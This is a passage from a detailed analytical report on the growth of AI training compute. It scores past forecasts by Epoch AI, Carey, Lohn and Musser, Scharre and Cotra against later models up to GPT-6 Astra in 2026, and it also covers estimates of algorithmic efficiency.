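In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributed about 40% of the growth in training compute among the ten largest models to the use of more chips. For the five largest models, the share was 48%. Faster chips and longer training runs accounted for the rest.

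Epoch AI checked its estimate of 4x to 5x growth a year by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The same projection extended to Gemini Ultra's release in December 2023 gives 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the model's estimated 5 × 10²⁵. But GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were both in the data used to estimate the growth rates. A stricter check uses only models released before GPT-3, which gives growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. A forecaster using those two rates in mid-2020 would have projected between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date, and between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ for Gemini Ultra's. Both models' estimated compute falls within these ranges. But the ranges are about 9-fold and 15-fold wide, so much of the precision of the 4x to 5x estimate came from using data that already included the outcomes.

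### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Models released after May 2024 give a proper test. A fair starting point is Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023.

If training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year, the record in February 2025 would have been 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two models trained with about that much compute came out that month, xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, and estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 33% utilisation the run would have used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of about 2 × 10²⁶.

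Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who recalled that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to train it across several. He described the aim as "another 10x jump". If he meant compute, the aim was 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which matches the middle value of the hardware-based estimate.

The projection for July 2025, nineteen months after the starting point, is 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run at that time, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast was right to within the accuracy of the estimates. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly five times the estimate for Grok 4.

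### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT release to use less than the one before. Earlier whole-number generations had each used about 100 times more than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Extending the 5x annual growth that Epoch AI had found for OpenAI's largest models to August 2025 also gives 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-5's training compute was therefore probably at least several times below OpenAI's own trend, while the field as a whole was still on trend.

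In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be useful, which until 2024 typically took about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason through problems step by step, which made extra post-training compute much more valuable. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could now match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve the performance that had required $200 million of pre-training.

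New post-training methods explain how OpenAI could use less compute, but it could also have applied them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and tasks and data that take months to prepare. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5's loss to a smaller Anthropic model on coding as "a big disaster". OpenAI may also have wanted a small model because it would be cheaper to run, although it could have achieved that by training a small model to imitate a large one.

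In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, from OpenAI and other developers, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would have brought training compute to 32 to 56 times GPT-4's over that period. Some models did keep to that pace, but they weren't clearly the best ones. Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, did not clearly beat its rivals on tests. In 2025, a forecast based on the compute trend would have been accurate for the largest training run but too high by a factor of about ten or more for the best model.

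### What the count includes

Reasoning models also make "training compute" harder to define. Their developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts takes compute that the usual formula of 6 operations per parameter per training token leaves out.

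Suppose a model with *N* parameters produces *G* tokens of attempts and then learns from a fraction *f* of them. Producing a token takes about 2*N* operations and learning from one takes about 6*N*, so

compute = 2*NG* + 6*NfG*

The total is 8*N per training token if the model learns from every token it generates, a third more than the usual formula gives, and 26*N if it learns from one in ten, more than four times what the formula gives. To estimate the total, an outsider who knows the parameter count would also need to know how many attempts the developer threw away.

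Estimates from hardware include the discarded attempts, but they are too high if they use a utilisation figure from pre-training. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when they produce text token by token than when they process it in bulk.

This also weakens Epoch AI's reason for leaving the two AlphaGo systems out of its preferred fit, because reasoning models use compute to generate their own attempts at problems, much as those systems used it to simulate games.

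Some of the compute used to develop a model falls outside its final training run. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that trained the large one. A similar question applies to experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than final training runs and serving users, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion that year to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

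OpenAI's total computing power kept growing during the dip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 4x a year, close to the old trend in training runs. The compute used in the final training run had been a fair proxy for a developer's total effort when both grew together, but at OpenAI in 2025 it fell while total compute rose.

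### Scoring the GPT-6 forecast

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI could not keep saving compute for long the way it had with GPT-5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good data or training tasks might prevent the increase.

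OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so the forecast can now be checked, but only against indirect evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is consistent with a return to larger training runs but does not establish one. According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, which cites Axios, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site in Texas, the largest cluster in its history. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds a training time of 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is not independent evidence of the run's size because it is the number of chips multiplied by the training hours and a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour.

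If the chips were Nvidia's GB200 generation, with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 100,000 of them at 33% utilisation would have delivered 6 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2 × 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning could lower Astra's figure. If it took half of the training time and ran at a quarter of the speed of pre-training, the total would be 4 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which overlaps with the top of the range for GPT-4.5. The forecast was probably right, but the evidence is press reports and an assumed chip type, and the result would reverse if Astra's figure were low and GPT-4.5's were high.

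Epoch AI also expected training compute to return to its earlier rate of growth, "though perhaps not for long", but the evidence is less favourable to this prediction. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from Gemini Ultra would give 2.3 × 10²⁷ to 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The rough figure for Astra, before any reduction for reinforcement learning, is between a seventh and a third of that. It is only 1.3 to 1.7 times the compute of Grok 4, which came 14 months earlier. An undisclosed run could have been larger.

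Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to use 400,000 chips. With the same chips and training time, that would mean about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the level the record would reach at the end of 2026 if it grew 4x a year. Huang gave no date, so his remark can't yet count as a forecast that the trend will resume.

### The figures published in late 2026

Epoch AI's headline rate has barely changed. *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The rise from the 2024 estimate of 4.2x doesn't show that growth has sped up, because the newer series covers only language models, starts two years later and uses the five largest models instead of ten.

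The new figure also provides little evidence about 2026. In May of that year, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. Its dashboard shows total growth of about 10,000-fold among the top five since 2020. At 5x a year from January 2020, growth would have reached that total after 5.7 years, in autumn 2025. Another year at the same pace would have brought it to about 50,000-fold.

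Many of the individual estimates are also weak. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵, a figure inferred from the model's test scores. If developers get better scores from the same compute, as they did with reasoning models, estimates like this will tend to be too high and could hide a slowdown in compute growth.

A shortage of chips at a single site does not explain the lack of new records. In December 2025 the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that rate, at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, a run of Grok 4's size would have taken about five weeks, and a four-month run could have reached 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers had other, perhaps better, uses for the chips. Company-wide spending on compute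 also kept rising. By the third quarter of 2026 it was growing by 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The lull from 2018 to 2020 shows why a period of slow growth may not mark a new, slower trend. The slow projection from 2022 failed badly because it extended that lull. But developers may now have a lasting reason to spend their compute elsewhere, which they did not have then. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. A count well below that could mean that training runs were no longer growing as fast, or that fewer of them could be estimated.

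## Forecasts that cost and supply would end the growth of training compute

If training compute grows faster than chips improve, the cost of the largest run keeps rising until nobody can pay it. In 2018 and again in 2022, researchers calculated when the trend OpenAI had reported, a doubling every 3.4 months, would reach that point. Later studies applied similar reasoning to the slower growth of the 2020s and also considered limits on electricity, chips and construction.

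### Calculating the date

Let *C* be the cost of today's largest training run and *B* the most that anyone could spend on one. Suppose training compute grows at a continuous rate *g* a year while the price of compute falls at a rate *h*. The cost of the largest run then grows at *g* − *h*, and after *t* years it is

cost = C × e^((g − h)t)

Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives the number of years until the run uses up the whole budget:

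t = ln(B/C) / (g − h)

A doubling time of *T* months corresponds to a rate of 8.32/*T*, so OpenAI's 3.4 months gives *g* = 2.45. If the price of compute halves every four years, *h* is 0.17. At those rates, the cost of a training run grows 2,000-fold, from $10 million today to $20 billion, in 3.3 years.

The date depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a large mistake about the budget changes the date very little. Raising *B* tenfold, to $200 billion, adds one year. Cheaper hardware doesn't add much either, because *h* is small compared with *g*. If the price halves every two years instead of four, the $20 billion run comes about three months later.

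An error in the growth rate matters far more. If compute grows 4.3x a year, the $20 billion run is 5.9 years away instead of 3.3. The formula can therefore show that very fast growth must end soon, but forecasters can't use it to predict when unless they already know how fast compute will grow.

### Carey's limits for companies and governments

Carey made this calculation in July 2018, two months after OpenAI published its trend. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute and assumed that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

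He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public rental price, but he thought Google's own costs were probably about a tenth of the public price. He set the private limit at $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. He set the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project had taken.

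| Who pays | Budget for one run | Years from July 2018 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | $20 billion | 3.5 to 4.5 | early 2022 to early 2023 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 5 to 6 | mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| The US government, if new hardware makes compute another 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | up to 10 | mid-2028 |

In his footnotes, Carey mistakenly used 0.97 orders of magnitude a year as the growth rate of compute. At a 3.5-month doubling time, compute grows tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Correcting this brings the dates in the first two rows forward by three to six months, which doesn't affect his conclusion.

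He described his dates as upper bounds and said the trend could end sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than expected. The trend ended well before the first of these dates, so they were correct as upper bounds but didn't predict when it would end. By late 2026, no known training run had cost close to $20 billion.

Carey also asked how much compute the trend would deliver before money ran out. Simulating a human brain for 18 years, at a middle estimate of 10¹⁸ operations per second, would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have reached this amount by early 2022, about three and a half years before the first known training run close to that size, Grok 4 in July 2025.

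### Lohn and Musser's dates

In January 2022 Lohn and Musser published a more detailed version of the argument for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They priced compute at $450 per petaflop/s-day, the cost of renting Google's chips if they ran constantly at their advertised top speed. They deliberately underestimated the price to avoid exaggerating the problem.

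On the 3.4-month trend line, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have taken just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. The line then passes the cost of several famous projects:

| Comparison | Cost | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
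| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP, if the price of compute stays constant | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |
| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubles every four years | over $20 trillion | November 2026 |
| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubles every two years | over $20 trillion | May 2027 |

A mistake about the budget has little effect on the forecast date. Lohn and Musser put the cost of the Apollo programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, but by Carey's figures NASA's entire budget was about 0.5% of GDP in its peak year. If Carey is right, the Apollo figure is about four times too high. Correcting it moves the date by only seven months.

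The starting point was further off. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest language model of late 2021, had used about 14,000 petaflop/s-days, around 1/75 of what the trend line predicted. Starting from that model would have moved the projected crossing from June 2026 to early 2028. Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. Elsewhere they acknowledged this shortfall and suspected that a slowdown had begun.

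In their CSET report, Lohn and Musser also calculated when the supply of chips would run out. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. At that rate, by December 2025 a single training run on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They based the number of chips on Nvidia's total shipments, assuming that data centres received the same share of units as of revenue. They warned that this would overstate the total, because data centre chips cost more than gaming chips. The overstatement was large. They had attributed 28 million of the 35 million chips to Nvidia, but according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Nvidia reportedly shipped only 2.64 million data centre chips in 2022. With a tenth of the chips, supply would have run out about 11 months earlier.

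The run Lohn and Musser described for December 2025 would have used about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute. By June 2026, when the trend line put the cost of a run at US GDP, no known run had cost much more than $1 billion, and perhaps none had cost that much. Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. They expected it to break within two to three years at the latest, but it had already broken, so this was a weak test of their forecast.

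Lohn and Musser wrongly expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in talent rather than try to outspend rivals. Training GPT-4 then took nearly 70 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Lohn and Musser had also called communication between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread a transformer over many more chips. Megatron-Turing NLG had used 4,480 chips. By 2025, xAI had trained Grok 3 on a cluster of more than 100,000.

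Spending also grew far beyond its 2022 level. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts expected AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion in 2026, well above even Lohn and Musser's inflated figure for Apollo. That total covers many models and their users, and some of it pays for future capacity and maintenance. Private companies were therefore willing to spend as much as a national project costs, but not to spend it all on a single training run.

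Different growth rates explain much of the gap between Lohn and Musser's forecast and later ones. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre 2024) reviews a 2023 projection by Lennart Heim that starts from a $9 million training run in 2022 and uses more recent growth rates. In Heim's projection, the cost of a training run reaches US GDP in the mid-2030s, almost a decade later than in Lohn and Musser's forecast.

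### The hypothetical GPT-4 and the real one

More than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, Lohn and Musser also estimated what it would require. They defined it as a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated the minimum compute from equations that OpenAI had published in 2020.

| | Lohn and Musser's hypothetical GPT-4 | Later estimates for the real GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 17.5 trillion | about 1.8 trillion |
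| Training compute | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chips and time | 7,600 for a year | about 25,000 for about 100 days |
| Cost | about $200 million | $40 million, or about $80 million at rental prices |

The compute figure was right to within a factor of two, but only because two large errors offset each other. By the usual formula, the predicted model would have trained on about 370 billion tokens. According to leaked details that Scharre cites, GPT-4 had a tenth as many parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens, and used a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters process each token.

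The cost estimate was two and a half to five times too high. A factor of two arises because the training run used half the compute that the estimate assumed. The rest is due to the price. Later estimates imply that OpenAI paid roughly $170 to $350 per petaflop/s-day, less than the $450 that Lohn and Musser intended as a low figure. The lowest estimate, from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, includes only electricity and the value that the hardware lost during training. Buying that hardware would have cost about $800 million.

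### Why growth slowed while money remained

The companies could easily have paid to keep the 2018 trend going for longer. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a training run would have needed 20,000 petaflop/s-days to be on the trend line. That would have cost around $26 million, allowing for chips running below their top speed, and Carey's limit for a private company was nearly 800 times that.

Engineering was a bigger obstacle. GPT-3 had already needed what was effectively one of the world's five largest supercomputers. By Lohn and Musser's figures, a training run that kept to the trend at the end of 2021 would have needed about 18,000 of Nvidia's best chips for a full year. Nobody was known to have trained a language model on that many chips, but OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 for GPT-4 the following year, so a company with a reason to try could overcome the obstacle.

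That reason seems to have been missing between 2018 and 2021. Developers could not be confident that a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would repay its cost. Lohn and Musser noted that OpenAI was busy turning GPT-3 into products such as Codex, which writes computer code, and suggested this as one explanation for GPT-4's delay. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described demand for the largest models as slowing.

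Epoch AI's more general account, from 2025, is that investors prefer to fund one increase at a time and see what it earns before deciding on the next, because returns are uncertain. If so, growth can slow whenever the last increase hasn't yet paid off, even if the company could afford a run many times larger. It can speed up again once products earn money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

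### The billion-dollar training run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* extended its cost trend of 2.4x a year and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. At that rate, costs would grow from GPT-4's $40 million to $1 billion by late 2026. The ends of the paper's 90% interval for the growth rate, 2.9x and 2.0x, would put the date at spring 2026 and late 2027 respectively.

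The best available comparison is GPT-6 Astra, which cost $500 million to $1 billion according to a press estimate. That estimate uses rental prices, which on average give costs about twice as high as the paper's main method. By the paper's method, Astra probably cost $250 million to $500 million, while the trend gives about $860 million for September 2026. The projection therefore looks too high by about 7 to 17 months of growth. But the forecast date hasn't arrived, and a developer may have trained a more expensive model without disclosing its size.

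What counts as a "billion-dollar run" also depends on which costs are included. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 already cost nearly $1 billion, and the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion. For GPT-4 and three other models, pay and shares for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of the full cost of development.

Dario Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, expected faster growth. According to the same paper, he predicted that a single training run would cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and that costs could reach $10 billion within the following two years. GPT-4.5 is the natural test of the 2024 prediction, assuming that OpenAI did most of the training that year. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and training time imply a cost of $220 million to $990 million, so Amodei could have been right only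 at the very top of the range. Astra's estimated cost is at most a tenth of the $10 billion he said was possible.

An older forecast of slower growth did better. Scharre reports that in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of advanced AI, estimated that the largest training runs would cost between $300 million and about $1 billion by 2025. Most of the cost range for GPT-4.5 falls within her estimate. She also assumed that spending would grow more slowly as runs became more expensive.

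### A thousand times GPT-4

Scharre used both kinds of growth in his projections for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He started from GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, using figures of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $50 million for that run. In one version, the compute of the largest runs keeps doubling every 7 months and their cost every 9.7 months, so a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute happens in 2028 and costs about $10 billion. In the other, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months each year, which delays a run of that size to 2030.

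He stressed that these figures were not predictions, and he called the rate of slowing arbitrary. They can still be compared with what happened:

| Year of training | Constant growth | Slowing growth | Largest run with an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $280 million | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $220 million | GPT-4.5: about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $1.5 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $720 million | GPT-6 Astra: 6 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $500 million to $1 billion |
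| 2027 | 8.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $3.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, $1.2 billion | not yet known |

Both versions were close for 2024. For 2026, the version with constant growth overestimates compute by a factor of about three to four, while the version with slowing growth overestimates it by at most a factor of two and gets the cost about right. The Astra figures are rough, but the version with the arbitrary slowdown has been more accurate so far.

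From Astra's level, training compute would have to grow about 5x to 6x a year to reach 1,000 times GPT-4's in 2028. To reach that level in 2030, it would have to grow only 2.2x to 2.4x a year, about half the rate of the early 2020s.

### Physical limits up to 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how large a training run would be physically possible, leaving aside whether companies would want to pay for it. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would probably be possible by the end of the decade. For each of four possible constraints, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow.

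| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data of all kinds | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
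| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the minimum time a training step takes. Data must pass through the model's layers in order, so adding chips cannot shorten a step indefinitely. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves the model very little. The length of a training run therefore limits the number of useful steps it can contain.

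Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B had required about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. It expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, a switch to less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training runs to last three times as long. Power demand would then rise only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

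Its central estimate of the power available to one developer was 8 gigawatts. This assumed that AI data centres in the United States would have 30 gigawatts, and that the largest company would control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run. The 80% now looks high, because Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the split between training, experiments and serving users at roughly a third each. If the company devoted only a third of its share to the run, it would have 3.3 gigawatts, too little for the 6-gigawatt run.

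Chip supply looks like less of a constraint. A run of that size would take almost 20 million H100 equivalents, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its supply would have to grow about 1.6x a year to reach that number by the end of 2030. Since 2024 the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year worldwide, according to Epoch AI, and since August 2024 the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months.

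To get from the largest training runs of 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, record training compute would have to grow 3.5x to 4x a year. Nobody can check the study's claim before 2030, and because the claim is about what is possible, it wouldn't be wrong just because companies chose not to do training runs that large. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, again judged that growth could continue until then. It listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

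### Longer waits for larger clusters

About a month before that report, Epoch AI had argued for the opposite view. It said developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but have to build infrastructure before they can get larger amounts of compute.

| Spending on compute | What it requires | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about 6 months |
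| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase therefore adds about a year to the wait. If investors want to see results before they pay for the next increase, longer waits mean slower growth. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the original essay gives a year per tenfold increase in its main argument and eight months near the end.

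So far, spending has grown faster than Epoch AI expected even without the delays. Epoch AI based its growth rate on OpenAI's annual compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year of 2.2x growth would have brought it to $29 billion. OpenAI instead committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

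The essay also said that training runs might keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because developers could devote a larger share of their compute to them. The largest known run has grown much more slowly since Grok 4. Growth in total compute, which was expected to slow first, has stayed closer to its earlier pace than growth in the largest run.

Money has not been the immediate problem, although the largest developers now plan projects that cost far more than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth.

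Waiting times have not yet slowed these companies, probably because they can take over compute that already exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could expand faster than the world built new capacity. This can't continue for long, because a share of about a quarter can grow at most fourfold. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. AI capital spending was already close to $1 trillion a year in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argued that a large acceleration in chip production would require "dramatic economic changes". The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* also forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029.

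## The estimate that better algorithms halve training compute every 16 months

Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this gain by how much less training compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The best-known early estimate comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which compared image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that the newest could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so algorithms had become about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

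### Retraining classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez, who had written the 2018 compute analysis with Amodei, and Brown used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained AlexNet and took its result as the target: for 79.1% of the images, the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one had used when it reached that accuracy, as OpenAI had done for AlexNet in 2018. A design could save compute by needing fewer passes through the training images or fewer operations per pass:

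| Design | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet needed more compute per pass than AlexNet but far fewer passes to train, while the two ShuffleNets needed less compute per pass and fewer passes. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made compute about 11 times cheaper.

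The result depends on some details of the training. The standard settings abruptly cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, after 30 passes, and many models reached the target just after the cut. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered the rate smoothly for every model except AlexNet, and this change often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. AlexNet also improved very little in the last third of its training. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes instead of 90, the total gain would have been 30x, which would lengthen the halving time only to about 18 months.

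Efficiency rose much faster on some other tasks. In translation, the transformer of 2017 matched a 2014 system called Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. Efficiency at Go and Dota 2 rose faster still, but over a year or less and within single research groups. The halving time for image recognition was 17 months when measured at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design.

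Hernandez and Brown thought that 44x probably understated progress. Their method starts counting once a system reaches some level of performance, so it leaves out the advances that made that level possible. Nobody knows, for example, how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown declined to forecast whether the trend would continue, but they multiplied the 25x gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in OpenAI's compute analysis, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". Long-range forecasters soon began to project this product of compute and algorithmic efficiency.

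### From image classifiers to Bio Anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. She based the estimates on biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain, and calculated when a developer could afford to train such a system. Better algorithms bring the date forward because they reduce the required compute every year.

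*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes Ajeya Cotra's section on algorithms. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. She also cited a 13-month halving time for software that solves a standard type of optimisation problem, and a secondhand summary of a 2013 study of six fields, which put halving times at 13 to 36 months. She deliberately chose a slower rate than these sources gave. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on narrow tasks with clear scores, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so its efficiency could improve only indirectly. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

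Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. According to Alexander, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023, both assumed progress of about 30% a year. That is a halving time of 32 months, twice Hernandez and Brown's estimate.

Cotra had sensible reasons for caution, but the same paper contained the translation result, equivalent to about 4x a year. Although that result came from comparing two systems, it was arguably a better guide to language models, which were already drawing much of the field's attention. Later work on language models suggests about 3x a year. Over five years, 3x a year makes compute 243 times more effective, while the image classifiers' 1.7x makes it 13 times more effective and Cotra's 1.3x less than four times. On a logarithmic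 scale, relying on image classifiers accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and Cotra's adjustment accounts for the rest.

### Estimates for language models

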